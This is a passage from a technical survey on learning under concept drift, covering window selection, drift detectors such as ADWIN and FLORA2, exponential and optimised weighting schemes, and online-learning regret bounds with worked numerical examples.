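The simulated regression illustrates this second advantage. Its target jumped abruptly between stable stretches of very different lengths. In the longest run, of 8,000 steps, the stretches lasted 100, 450, 25 and 450 steps in turn. Huang and Wang compared their rule with fixed windows of 20, 90 and 400 examples and with training on everything. Their rule had the lowest total excess risk, both here and in the simulated optimisation problem. Abrupt jumps and long stable stretches suit a rule of this kind, and the comparison gives little evidence about slow, continuous drift.

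### Windows that shrink when something changes

Other methods let the window grow by default and cut it when there are signs of drift. An early example is FLORA2, from *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. Widmer and Kubat designed it for changes that may be large but are fairly rare. They wanted it to recover quickly after a change, and accepted that its error could be high for a while.

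FLORA2 describes a concept with simple combinations of features, such as "colour is white and temperature is low". It sorts these descriptions into those that match only positive examples in the window, those that match only negative ones, and those that match both. It keeps the third group in reserve, because a description can return to active use when the window drops an old example that contradicted it.

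Falling accuracy on recent predictions suggests drift. So does a hypothesis that needs many conditions to cover few positive examples, as happens when it has to fit two incompatible concepts at once. FLORA2 drops the oldest 20% of its window if accuracy is below a set threshold and falling, or if the hypothesis covers too few positive examples per condition. Ten such cuts in a row would leave about a tenth of the original examples. The user sets both thresholds, and Widmer and Kubat give no guarantee for the resulting error. A later version, FLORA3, also stores old hypotheses and tries them again when it detects a possible change, which helps with recurring drift.

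ADWIN (adaptive windowing) replaces these hand-set levels with a statistical test. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, apply it to a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's record of right and wrong predictions. After each new value, ADWIN tries different splits of the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part.

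For parts of length n₀ and n₁ in a window of m = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

√(ln(4m/δ)/(2h)), with h = n₀n₁/m.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the same formula but defines h as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which is twice as large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the deviation of averages, limits false alarms to δ only for the smaller value.

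Suppose a classifier made errors on 10% of 800 older messages and on 30% of the latest 200, and δ is 0.05. Then h is 160, the logarithm of 4,000/0.05 is 11.3, and the threshold is √(11.3/320), or 0.188. The error rates differ by 0.20, which is above the threshold, so ADWIN cuts the window. When only 100 of the newer messages had arrived, the threshold was 0.25, so a difference of 0.20 would not have triggered a cut. On average, the cut comes after about 171 new messages. If the error rate had jumped from 0% to 100%, six new messages would have been enough.

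Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on ADWIN's false cuts and missed changes. If the average stays constant throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window at any given step with probability at most δ. If the true averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than twice the threshold, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The first bound applies to each step separately, so with δ = 0.05 it allows an average of up to 50 false cuts in 1,000 steps.

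ADWIN's test is closely related to Mazzetto and Upfal's. Their rule also compares two parts of a window, because the difference between the last m and last 2m examples is half the difference between the newer and older halves of those 2m. ADWIN responds sooner largely because it follows a single series of numbers instead of every hypothesis in a class. But it can also miss more, because it doesn't detect a change that leaves the current classifier's error rate the same, even if a different hypothesis has become much better.

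Slow drift is harder for ADWIN than abrupt change. Suppose it tracks the average of a series of zeros and ones, and the probability of a one rises from around 0.5 by 0.001 per step. Wherever ADWIN splits the window, the averages of the two parts differ by about half the window's length times 0.001. Ignoring noise, this difference first exceeds ADWIN's threshold when the window holds about 440 values. The best fixed window for the same series holds about 80.

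### The objection that drift detection is ill-posed

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detectors can't establish whether the data has drifted, because the result depends on how someone chose the two sets of examples being compared. In one of their examples, a mean rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the window in the middle gives two averages about 5 apart, although the means at the two ends differ by 10. Moving the split towards one end brings the average of the shorter part closer to the mean at that end, but takes the other average further from the mean at the opposite end. Placing the split well would require already knowing how the data changes.

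Real data rarely comes with a record of when the concept changed, so nobody can say which of a drift detector's alarms were correct. A detector can improve accuracy without finding any drift, because each alarm makes the classifier retrain on recent data, and frequent retraining helps in the many streams where neighbouring examples resemble each other. The higher accuracy that researchers often cite therefore doesn't show that the alarms were correct.

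Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on 11 real or partly real data streams. They combined a simple classifier, naive Bayes, with ADWIN, and compared it with the same classifier reset at fixed intervals, usually every 60 examples. The fixed schedule was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams, but much less accurate on the two insect streams (54% against 63% on one, 39% against 53% on the other). When the classifier was a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, the fixed schedule was more accurate on only 5 streams. On a stream of forest types, repeating the previous label was right 91% of the time, more often than any of the learning methods, so accuracy on such a stream is weak evidence of whether a method has recognised drift.

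The experiments used default settings throughout, so tuning might change the ranking. They support the claim that higher accuracy isn't evidence of correct detection, but not the broader claim that detectors are useless. The authors say that the theory remains valid and that detection still has a purpose, though not the one it currently serves.

They also say that the dilemma affects any choice of training window, which would include the rules that only compare errors. Those rules avoid the difficulty of checking alarms, however. Mazzetto and Upfal's rule does not report that a change took place at a particular moment. Its guarantee concerns the error of the resulting hypothesis, which a user can measure on the examples that arrive next. If the rule misses a small change, the guarantee already accounts for the added error.

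These rules still depend on how the data is divided. Each rule uses the most recent examples to represent the current target, so it has no reliable reference if the target moves substantially within even the shortest useful window. The choice of comparisons also matters, because a rule that stops at the first clear difference can miss a longer window whose errors cancel, as with the two alternating targets.

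The thresholds are also valid only if the examples are independent. If each message arrives in ten consecutive copies, the standard deviation of an average is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. A threshold meant to be two standard deviations is then only 0.63, and more than half of all comparisons raise a false alarm when there is no drift. Spacing the copies further apart or raising the threshold would help, but the learner first has to know about the dependence.

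### Validation on the newest examples

In a common alternative that needs no threshold, the learner sets aside the newest v examples, trains on windows of different lengths that end just before them, and keeps the length that gives the lowest error on those v examples. This works with any model, including those for which bounds based on VC dimension are far too loose.

Under drift, however, setting aside a block for validation favours windows that are too short. The training data ends before the block, so every candidate is more out of date during validation than it will be in use, and this extra lag adds more error to long windows than to short ones. For the mean that rises by Δ per step, the window length m with the lowest expected error on a block of length v satisfies m²(m + v) = 2σ²/Δ². With σ = 1, Δ = 0.01 and v = 50, this gives 17 readings, whereas the best length in use is 27.

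The learner can avoid this bias by predicting each of the last v examples from the m examples immediately before it. Every prediction then has the same lag as in actual use, but the learner must refit each candidate v times. The comparison is still noisy. In the same example, windows of 27 and 64 differ in mean squared error by 0.065. With 50 validation readings, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 0.07, so the learner will fairly often choose the worse window.

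Using more validation examples reduces the noise, but the additional examples are older and come from a time when a different window may have been best. Choosing v therefore involves the same compromise as choosing m. Han and colleagues choose the validation window adaptively as well, using comparisons similar to Lepski's.

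## Giving old examples less weight instead of dropping them

With a window of 400, an example 400 steps old counts as much as the newest one, while an example 401 steps old doesn't count at all. If the target moves gradually, those two examples are almost equally out of date, so it's hard to justify treating them so differently. At the end of their 1994 paper, Helmbold and Long suggested giving examples gradually decreasing weights, and wondered whether this "might significantly improve on the simple 'minimize disagreements' algorithm".

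### Weighted ERM

Let an example's age be the number of steps between it and the step the learner has to predict, so the newest example has age 1. Weighted ERM gives each example of age i a weight wᵢ, where the weights add up to one, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest weighted sum of losses. A window is the special case in which wᵢ is 1/m up to age m and zero beyond it. The most common alternative is exponential weights,

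wᵢ = α(1 − α)^(i−1),

in which each example counts for a fraction α less than the one after it. With α = 0.01, the weight halves about every 69 steps.

The average age of the examples, Σ i·wᵢ, and the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², describe much of what a weighting does. A weighted average of independent readings with noise variance σ² has variance σ²Σwᵢ², so the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted readings whose average would have the same variance.

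| | Average age | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Window of m | (m + 1)/2 | m |
| Exponential weights with rate α | 1/α | 2/α − 1 |

If α = 2/(m + 1), both numbers are the same for the two weightings. A window of 27 corresponds to α = 1/14, for example, and a window of 199 to α = 0.01. (The formulas for exponential weights assume a long archive.)

The effective sample size also matters for problems other than averages. Brock and Nagler prove bounds on the statistical error of weighted ERM in which it takes the place of the window size m. For a linear model with p features and squared loss, their bound is of order p divided by the effective sample size, up to a logarithm. The bound holds for all the weightings in a family at once, so a learner can choose among them after seeing the data.

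### Windows and exponential weights on a moving average

When the target is a drifting mean, the expected squared error of any weighting is σ²Σwᵢ² plus the expected square of the weighted drift. If the mean rises by Δ at every step, the weighted drift is Δ times the weighted average age of the examples. Exponential weights and the corresponding window then have the same error, so at their best settings they perform equally well.

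The non-negative weights that minimise the error fall in a straight line to zero as examples age. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, they reach zero at an age of about 39, and the error is 0.052, compared with 0.057 for the best window. As the drift slows, the reduction in error approaches 8%.

Negative weights can reduce the error much more, because they let the learner extrapolate a trend. Brock and Nagler's theory covers one such scheme, Brown's double exponential smoothing, which multiplies exponential weights by a factor that falls with age and eventually turns negative. In the same example, with a rate of 0.02, its error is 0.025. But like fitting a straight line, it works this well only if the mean keeps moving in the same direction.

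For a random walk with steps of standard deviation τ, exponential weights have a real advantage. The step that the mean took j steps ago affects the error in proportion to the total weight of examples at least that old, which is (1 − α)^(j−1). Adding up the squares gives a drift part of τ²/(α(2 − α)), so the total error is

(ασ² + τ²/α)/(2 − α).

For small α, the error is about ασ²/2 + τ²/(2α). It is smallest near α = τ/σ, where it is about στ. The best window has an error of about 1.15στ, so exponential weights reduce the error by about 13%. No other weighting does better for a random walk with a long history.

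After one large jump, a window works better than exponential weights, which can't reduce the influence of readings from before the jump without also reducing the influence of useful readings from after it. The table compares the best settings for σ = 1 and a long archive, with 20 readings since each jump.

| How the mean moved | Best m | Error | Best α | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, by 0.01 per step | 27 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.057 |
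| Random walk with steps of 0.01 | 173 | 0.0116 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| One jump of 0.25 | 33 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| One jump of 1 | 21 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| One jump of 10 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.124 |

Exponential weights do better than the window after the small jump because they include many old readings at little weight each, which reduces noise while adding little drift error. The window can only add old readings at full weight.

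These settings require knowing when the jump happened. If the learner instead keeps m at 27 or α at 1/14 throughout, exponential weights adapt faster at first. Ten readings after a jump, 48% of their weight is still on readings from before it, compared with 63% for the window. The window has less weight than the exponential average on those old readings after about 21 new ones, and none after 27. At that point the exponential average still has 13.5% of its weight on them, so a jump of 10 leaves its estimate off by 1.35.

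### An answer to Helmbold and Long's question

Gradual weights cannot help much in the worst case. For half-spaces and boxes, and in the agnostic setting, ERM on a window already tolerates drift within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the limit for any algorithm.

A constant factor can still matter in practice. In the example where the threshold rises by 0.001 per step, with enough examples at each step to remove the effect of chance, weighted ERM settles at the weighted median of the past thresholds. Its lag therefore depends on the median age of the examples instead of the average age. A window of 400 has a median age of about 200 and misclassifies 20% of inputs. The corresponding exponential weights put half their total weight on the last 139 examples and misclassify about 14%. A window of about 277 would have the same lag, but its effective sample size would be 277, compared with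 400 for the exponential weights.

How much giving old examples less weight helps depends on the problem. For moving averages, replacing the best window with exponential weights gives a gain of 0 to 13% under the two kinds of continuous drift, but a loss after a large jump.

### Memory and computation

Exponential weights can take much less computation than a window. The 2018 paper *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* describes both methods for classifiers that store counts, such as how often a word has appeared in spam. With a window, the learner has to keep the examples in a queue so that it can subtract the oldest one from the counts when a new one arrives. With exponential weights, the learner multiplies every stored count by a constant before adding the new example, and can then delete that example.

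*Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) lists the same saving for a method that detects unusual observations, and adds that predictions from a window may change suddenly. An unusual example has full influence until it leaves the window, whereas under exponential weights its influence fades.

The memory saved depends on the model. Averages, counts and least-squares regression need only a few running sums. A decision tree that the learner rebuilds from scratch needs the stored examples, though the learner can drop them once their weight is negligible. With α = 1/14, all examples older than 100 steps together have less than 0.1% of the weight.

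The discount rate can change over time. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (2017) applies discounting to least squares and gives each step its own discount factor. An example's weight is the product of the factors since it arrived, so one very small factor would remove nearly all influence of the past at once, much like cutting a window to exclude examples from before a jump in the target.

### Weights for random shifts

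Exponential weights are optimal for estimating an average that follows a random walk, but most learners predict something more complicated. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives weights for a general model under a particular kind of drift. The data comes in periods, such as weeks, with several examples in each, and the paper's method, RIDER, chooses one weight per period.

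Jeong and colleagues' drift model starts from a fixed parent distribution and divides the possible examples into many small regions. In each period, the model multiplies the probability of each region by a random factor that averages one. The factors are independent between regions but correlated over time, so a region that is unusually common this week may well be common next week too. The model describes the sum of many small, unpredictable changes, and they intend it for the drift that remains after the learner has accounted for trends and seasons.

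Let W₀ be a region's factor in the period to be predicted and Wₖ its factor k periods earlier. With many examples and regions, the expected excess risk is proportional to

E[(W₀ − Σ wₖWₖ)²] + Σ wₖ²rₖ,

where rₖ is the number of regions divided by the number of examples in period k. The first term measures how poorly the weighted past distributions match the new one. The second measures sampling noise. Unlike the bounds in most of the theory, this is an equality in the limit, so minimising it gives the weights that are truly best under the model.

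For instance, suppose the learner has data from two months, the factors have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 between consecutive months and 0.64 between months two apart. With unlimited data, the newer month should get 90% of the weight. With ten examples per region it should get 77%, and with one, 57%. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) finds the same pattern when a learner compares models on several past periods. Its error bound supports giving more weight to the newest periods when each period has many observations, and spreading the weight more evenly when each has few.

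Jeong and colleagues show that three common practices come out as special cases:

- **Pooling all data** is optimal when sampling noise is much larger than drift. Each period then gets weight in proportion to its number of examples.
- **Using the latest period** is optimal when sampling noise is negligible and the factors follow a first-order autoregression, in which each factor is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a constant and fresh noise.
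- **Exponential weights** are optimal when sampling noise is negligible and the noise in one period also partly reverses in the next (an ARMA(1,1) process).

The autoregressive and exponential cases both spread part of the weight evenly over all periods. In the autoregressive case, this part is 1 − φ, and the latest period gets the remaining φ on top of its even share. With φ = 0.8 and 52 weeks of data, each older week gets only 0.4% of the weight, but together they get almost 20%. The even part arises because the factors keep returning to their average, which makes the whole archive informative about the parent distribution. It disappears only as φ approaches one, when the factors behave more like a random walk.

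In practice the learner has to estimate the weights. One version of RIDER mixes equal weights, extra weight on the latest period and exponential weights, and chooses the proportions by cross-validation. The other version picks several simple statistics, such as the average of each input, and finds the weights on past periods that best reproduce those statistics in later periods.

### How RIDER did in tests

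The first test used Yearbook, a dataset of American school portraits in which the task is to predict a person's gender. Jeong and colleagues took 11 kinds of neural network that other researchers had trained on portraits from before 1970. They kept the features each network had learned, trained a small new network on them with the examples weighted by RIDER, and tested it on later portraits.

Accuracy rose for 10 of the 11 methods, by about 3 percentage points on average. With ordinary ERM, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. A method that protects what a network learned earlier gained the most, from 77.5% to 83.1%. Accuracy fell only for GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-performing group of examples, from 76.4% to 76.2%. The results don't include the same small network trained with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Each figure is also an average over only three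 networks, whose accuracies often differed by several points.

In the second test, a linear model refitted every week predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012. RIDER had lower error than both pooling and a ten-week window, but did not differ clearly from exponential weights (p = 0.57). Its weights also looked much like exponential ones on average. Jeong and colleagues suggest this may explain why exponential weights work well in finance. However, they had required the weights never to rise with age and had capped them using exponential weights as a reference, so part of the resemblance came from these constraints.

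The test is weaker evidence about windows than it seems. The exponential weights had half-lives of 6, 9 or 12 weeks, which give effective sample sizes of roughly 16 to 34 weeks. "Pooling" weighted the last 26 to 78 weeks equally, with the length chosen by cross-validation, so it was itself a long window. Jeong and colleagues tried no window between 10 and 26 weeks, where a good one may lie.

In a third test, on New York taxi rides, the best weights did not fall with age. The task was to predict ride durations in late December 2022 from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Jeong and colleagues used travel speeds in November to judge how similar the years were. The method usually gave 2020 no weight and gave 2019 slightly more than 2021, probably because of the pandemic. A window or exponential weights could not have dropped 2020 while keeping 2019. The method had lower error than pooling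 the three years or using 2021 alone.

### Weights from measured discrepancies

Mohri and Muñoz Medina choose weights without assuming a particular kind of drift, but they need to know how far each past distribution is from the present one. They run an online learner, which produces a new hypothesis after every example, and predict with a weighted average of these hypotheses. The weights minimise

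λΣwₜ² + Σwₜ(discrepancy between step t and the present + loss of hypothesis t on its next example).

The first term favours spreading the weight, and the user sets its strength, λ. Computers can solve this kind of problem quickly. In the solution, each hypothesis's weight falls linearly as its sum in brackets rises, and is zero beyond a cutoff. If the losses are equal and discrepancy grows in proportion to age, the weights fall linearly with age, which was also the best shape for a steadily rising average.

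The discrepancies are hard to obtain because the learner can estimate them only if it has many unlabelled inputs from each period and the labelling rule stays fixed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's only experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data and giving the method the true discrepancies. The method had lower error than averaging all the hypotheses or only the last 100.

Even correct discrepancies can lead to weights that discount old examples too quickly. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) studies exponential weights for linear regression with squared loss. When the best predictor moves slightly, the excess risk grows with the square of the movement, whereas the discrepancy grows in proportion to it. If one coefficient drifts by up to 0.001 per step, the bound based on discrepancy suggests an average example age of about 32 steps, ignoring constants, while the bound based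 on the predictor's movement suggests 100.

Discrepancy can also be positive when old data is perfectly good, as in the example of the noisier sensor or when a linear model is correct and only the distribution of inputs changes. In such cases, a learner that relied on discrepancy would discard useful examples. Brock and Nagler don't offer a way to choose weights from data, and they note that doing so requires further assumptions about the target.

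### Wavelets instead of a window

Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data decide how much each stretch of the past counts, without choosing a window or a rate. Let A(m) be the average of the last m readings. With eight readings, the latest one can be written as

A(8) + [A(4) − A(8)] + [A(2) − A(4)] + [A(1) − A(2)].

Each bracket describes change at one timescale. Baby and colleagues shrink each bracket towards zero by an amount that reflects its noise, and set it to zero if its magnitude is below that amount. The result is their estimate of the current mean, which equals the average of the whole archive if every bracket is set to zero. This is soft thresholding with Haar wavelets, an established way to remove noise from signals.

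The rules based on Lepski's method test the same differences, but here no single test ends the search, so a large difference at one timescale still counts even if the difference at another is small. The drawback is that real changes shrink too. Suppose σ = 1, the older half of 1,024 readings has mean 0 and the newer half has mean 1. Ignoring noise, A(1,024) is 0.5 and A(512) is 1. The recommended threshold for this difference is about 0.2, so the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 and the estimate is 0.8, whereas a window of 512 would give 1.

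Baby and colleagues prove that the method's error is within logarithmic factors of Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee, also without knowledge of the drift. Other wavelets can represent smooth trends with few terms, which may reduce the error further. For classification, the method estimates each hypothesis's current loss in the same way and picks the hypothesis with the lowest estimate. This takes one minimisation instead of one for each doubling of the window, but the objective is more complicated than an ordinary average loss.

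In simulations with 500 readings and a known noise level, wavelets usually did much better than Mazzetto and Upfal's method. On a smooth signal that oscillates at a changing speed, with moderate noise, the mean squared error was 0.51 for theirs, 0.10 for Haar wavelets and 0.01 for a smoother wavelet. But their method used its very cautious theoretical threshold, and its error was about 0.51 at every noise level, which suggests that it seldom detected the drift. On a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, with the noise level unknown, the methods performed much more similarly, and Haar wavelets were often the worst.

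Baby and colleagues also used wavelets to choose among models that predict apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months. Each month, the method chose from ten candidates, covering two kinds of model and five training windows, after smoothing their validation errors over time. When 1% of the data was available for validation, Haar wavelets gave a test error of 0.072, compared with 0.079 for the adaptive validation window of Han and colleagues. With 5%, Haar wavelets had the higher error, 0.074 compared with 0.072.

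## Tracking a moving target in online learning

The theory so far mostly concerns how well a learner does at one moment. In online learning, which grew out of the game theory of the 1950s, researchers usually add up a learner's losses over a whole period. Many online learning methods store only a current prediction, which they adjust after each new example. Such a learner has no window, but it still has to forget old examples, and choosing how fast involves the same compromise as choosing m.

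### Three ways to judge a learner

Helmbold and Long wanted the learner to track the target, meaning that after a start-up period its probability of a mistake must stay below ε at every step. A weaker goal is to make few mistakes in total. Suppose the target changes completely every 10,000 steps and the learner needs 100 examples to recover. The learner errs on only about 1% of all examples, but it can't track the target for any small ε because it does badly after each change.

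Neither goal suits noisy labels, because even a learner that knows the target gets some of them wrong. Regret removes this unavoidable part by subtracting the loss of a benchmark from the learner's total loss. There are three common versions:

- Static regret uses the best single hypothesis for the whole period, chosen in hindsight.
- Dynamic regret uses the best hypothesis at each separate step.
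- Adaptive regret is the largest static regret on any stretch of consecutive steps.

A learner can have almost no static regret and still predict badly. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives essentially this example. A learner predicts a target that is 0 for the first half of the period and 1 for the second half. Its loss at each step is the squared difference between the prediction and the target. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 at every step, while the best sequence of predictions has no loss. The table shows three learners over 1,000 steps, with noiseless readings.

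| Prediction | Dynamic regret | Static regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 250 | 0 | 125 |
| Average of all readings | 250 | about 0 | 250 |
| Average of the last 50 readings | 17 | −233 | 17 |

The average of all readings does as well as the best fixed prediction, but only because its perfect predictions in the first half offset its poor ones in the second. At the end it still predicts about 0.5. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, point out that methods with low static regret tend towards the best fixed choice, and call the goal "too encumbered with the past to be able to shift rapidly". They proposed adaptive regret instead, which reveals the problem here because it also measures regret over the second half alone.

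Adaptive regret is limited by using a single bound for stretches of every length. If the loss at each step is at most 1, a bound of 1,000 guarantees nothing about stretches shorter than 1,000 steps. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) therefore requires near-optimal performance on every stretch relative to its length, and shows how to convert standard online methods to achieve this.

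### From total regret to error per step

Huang and Wang bound the dynamic regret of their rule for choosing windows. With d parameters, one example per step and N steps, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- d + N^(1/3)(dV)^(2/3) + V if the expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards around its minimum at least as fast as some parabola;
- √(dN) + N^(2/3)(dV)^(1/3) + V if the loss is only Lipschitz, which means that its steepness has a limit.

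The path length V is the sum of the distances between successive best predictors in the strongly convex case, and the sum of the largest changes in expected loss in the Lipschitz case.

We can compare these bounds with the error of a window by assuming that the target moves by Δ at every step, so V = NΔ, and dividing the bounds by N. The terms d/N and √(d/N) come from finding the first target, and they approach zero as N grows. The last term becomes Δ, which is small next to the middle term. This leaves the middle term, which is (dΔ)^(2/3) per step for strongly convex losses and (dΔ)^(1/3) for Lipschitz losses.

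Both rates appeared earlier, Δ^(2/3) for the squared error of the best window on a steadily moving average and (dΔ)^(1/3) for the excess error in agnostic classification. The exponents differ because squared loss is nearly flat around its minimum. For an average, the learner's distance from the target is of order Δ^(1/3), so its squared error is of order Δ^(2/3).

Huang and Wang also prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors, unless V is very large. Such proofs, as Besbes and colleagues explain for a similar bound, divide the period into blocks of k steps. At the start of each block, a coin flip picks one of two targets that are too close together for k examples to tell them apart reliably. For an average with σ = 1, the gap is about 1/√k. The learner then loses about 1/k per step, and the target moves by about 1/√k per block, or k^(−3/2) per step. Setting k^(−3/2)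 equal to Δ gives k = Δ^(−2/3) and a loss of order Δ^(2/3) per step. With Δ = 0.001, the blocks last 100 steps and the targets are 0.1 apart. If loss is proportional to the gap instead of its square, the same blocks give a loss of about Δ^(1/3) per step.

Even a small total movement can greatly increase regret. Besbes and colleagues compare the best possible regret with and without change for learners that see only a noisy gradient (the direction and steepness of the loss at their current prediction). For a fixed target and convex losses, the best possible regret is of order √N, or 1,000 for N = 1,000,000. If the losses may change by a total of V = 1, it is of order N^(2/3), or 10,000. A single jump of size 1 would add far less regret, because the learner would soon detect it. The worst case spreads the movement over about 100 shifts of 0.01, each of which takes some 10,000 examples to detect.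 Change stops mattering only when V is below about 1/√N, here 0.001.

For strongly convex losses, Besbes and colleagues find a rate of √(VN). It looks different from N^(1/3)V^(2/3) because their V measures changes in the loss rather than the target's path length. Suppose a mean jumps between 0.45 and 0.55 every 100 steps. Its path length is 0.001 per step, so N^(1/3)V^(2/3) gives 0.001^(2/3) = 0.01 per step. For predictions between 0.45 and 0.55, the squared loss changes by at most 0.01 per jump, or 0.0001 per step, so √(VN) also gives √0.0001 = 0.01 per step.

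### Why counting segments can give a tighter bound

Huang and Wang's main bounds use the number of quasi-stationary segments, J, instead of path length. A segment is a stretch in which the target moves too little to matter compared with the noise. For strongly convex losses, the regret is at most of order Jd, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because i steps into a segment, the learner has about i useful examples and an excess risk of about d/i. Over a segment of k steps, this adds up to about d ln k, so a long segment adds little more regret than a short one. For Lipschitz losses, the excess risk is √(d/i), which adds up to 2√(dk). Over N steps split into J equal segments, the total is 2√(JdN).

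For the four patterns compared earlier, each with a path length of about 1,000 over 1,000,000 steps, the bound based on path length is about 10,000. With d = 1, the bound based on segments equals the number of segments, which ranges from about 10,000 for the large zigzags to 1 for the small ones. Path length includes every movement, even those that cancel out or are too small to affect the best window. It also doesn't depend on when the movement happens, so a bound based on it must hold for the worst distribution over time. In the uneven zigzags, all the movement happens in the first 1,000 steps, and the learner can't lose more than about 1,000 in those steps.

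### Restarting

Online gradient descent is a standard method that stores no examples. After each example, the learner moves its parameters a small step in the direction that would have lowered its loss on that example. For convex losses and a suitable step size, its static regret over k steps is of order √k.

Besbes and colleagues turn a method with low static regret into one with low dynamic regret by restarting it every k steps. If G(k) is the static regret over k steps, the dynamic regret is at most

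(N/k)G(k) + 2kV,

with N/k rounded up. The first term adds up the static regret of all the blocks. The second is the cost of comparing the learner with a single choice per block. If the losses change by a total of v within a block, the best choice for any one step in it is at most 2v worse than the best choice at any other step. Over k steps that costs at most 2kv, and adding up all the blocks gives 2kV.

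With G(k) = √k and V = NΔ, the bound per step is 1/√k + 2kΔ. This is the same trade-off as in √(d/m) + mΔ, with the block length k in place of m. Besbes and colleagues set k to (N/V)^(2/3), which equals Δ^(−2/3). The best agnostic window also scales as Δ^(−2/3).

The resemblance isn't perfect, because a restarted learner's memory grows from zero to k examples and then drops back to zero. The learner can soften the drop by starting each block from its last prediction. Besbes and colleagues introduced restarts mainly to simplify the analysis, but in most of their simulations restarting did at least as well as a fixed step size.

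Choosing the block length requires an estimate of V. Suppose N = 1,000,000 and the block length is set for V = 1, so the learner restarts every 10,000 steps. If V is really 32, the regret guarantee is about 320,000. With the right block length of about 1,000 steps, it would be about 32,000.

### A constant step size

A gradient learner can also forget without restarting if its steps never shrink. Take the loss ½(x − y)², where x is the prediction and y the reading. Its gradient is x − y, so with step size η the new prediction is

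x − η(x − y) = (1 − η)x + ηy.

This is the exponentially weighted average with rate η. A step size of η therefore corresponds to a window of m = 2/η − 1 readings, so a step size of 0.02 corresponds to a window of 99. If the step size instead shrinks as 1/t, the prediction is the plain average of all t readings so far. That suits a fixed target, but after 10,000 steps a new reading has a weight of only 0.0001.

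For losses without curvature, 1/η², rather than 1/η, corresponds to the window length m. Besbes and colleagues prove that a constant step size η proportional to Δ^(1/3) achieves the best possible rate for convex losses. The best window is of order Δ^(−2/3), which matches 1/η², while 1/η is only of order Δ^(−1/3). Over k steps, the learner's average regret against a fixed choice is of order 1/(ηk) + η, in suitable units. The first term comes from starting in the wrong place, and it takes about 1/η² steps to fall to the level of the second. With Δ = 0.001, η is about 0.1 and 1/η² is about 100, the same as the block length for restarts.

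The difference arises because the slope of squared loss gets steeper as the prediction gets further from the target. Each step removes a fraction η of the distance, so an old error fades within a few multiples of 1/η steps. A loss with a constant slope produces the same size of correction at every distance, and noise can easily hide that correction when the slope is slight.

### Sharing weight among experts

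Another group of methods combines the predictions of n "experts", which may be people, rules or trained models. The learner gives each expert a weight and lowers it when the expert predicts badly, for example by halving it after each mistake.

This works well if one expert is best throughout, but it makes the learner slow to adapt when the best expert changes. Suppose expert B has made 100 more mistakes than expert A, and then conditions change so that B is always right. A has to make 100 mistakes before B's weight catches up. Recovery takes longer if the old conditions lasted longer.

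*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this with a method called fixed share. After each step, the learner takes a small fraction γ of each expert's weight and divides it among the other experts. With 10 experts and γ = 0.001, B's weight never falls below about 1/9,000 of A's. Since 2^13 is about 8,000, B catches up after about 13 mistakes by A.

The benchmark for such methods, set out in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010), divides the data into segments and picks an expert for each, possibly in hindsight. With K switches in N steps, Herbster and Warmuth's extra loss over the best such choice is of order

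K ln n + K ln(N/K).

The first part is roughly the extra loss from not knowing which experts to use, and the second from not knowing when to switch. With 100 experts and 10 switches in 10,000 steps, the sum is about 115. There are about 10^55 ways to place the switches and pick the experts, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 128. The learner therefore does nearly as well as if it had tried every combination, though it stores only one weight per expert. If the loss on each step is at most 1, another version of the method replaces N in the bound with the loss of the best combination, so the extra loss no longer depends on the length of the period.

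The average time between switches, 1/γ, corresponds to m. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) defines the switching rate of the best partition as roughly the number of segments divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.001 in this example. The learner uses the experts' whole record when γ = 0 and none of it when γ = 1.

Fixed share limits how much the experts' old losses affect their weights, but it doesn't limit how much old data affects the experts themselves. If every expert is a model trained on the full archive, all of them may be out of date. One remedy is to train the experts on windows of different lengths, so that the learner in effect shifts weight between window lengths.

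### Learners of different ages

Hazan and Seshadhri's method resembles this remedy. It keeps starting new copies of a standard online learner, and each copy learns from all the examples since its own start. A copy that started 200 steps ago effectively has a window of 200. The method gives more weight to copies that have predicted well, so after the target jumps, copies that started soon afterward come to get the most weight. The age of these copies serves as m, which nobody has to set in advance.

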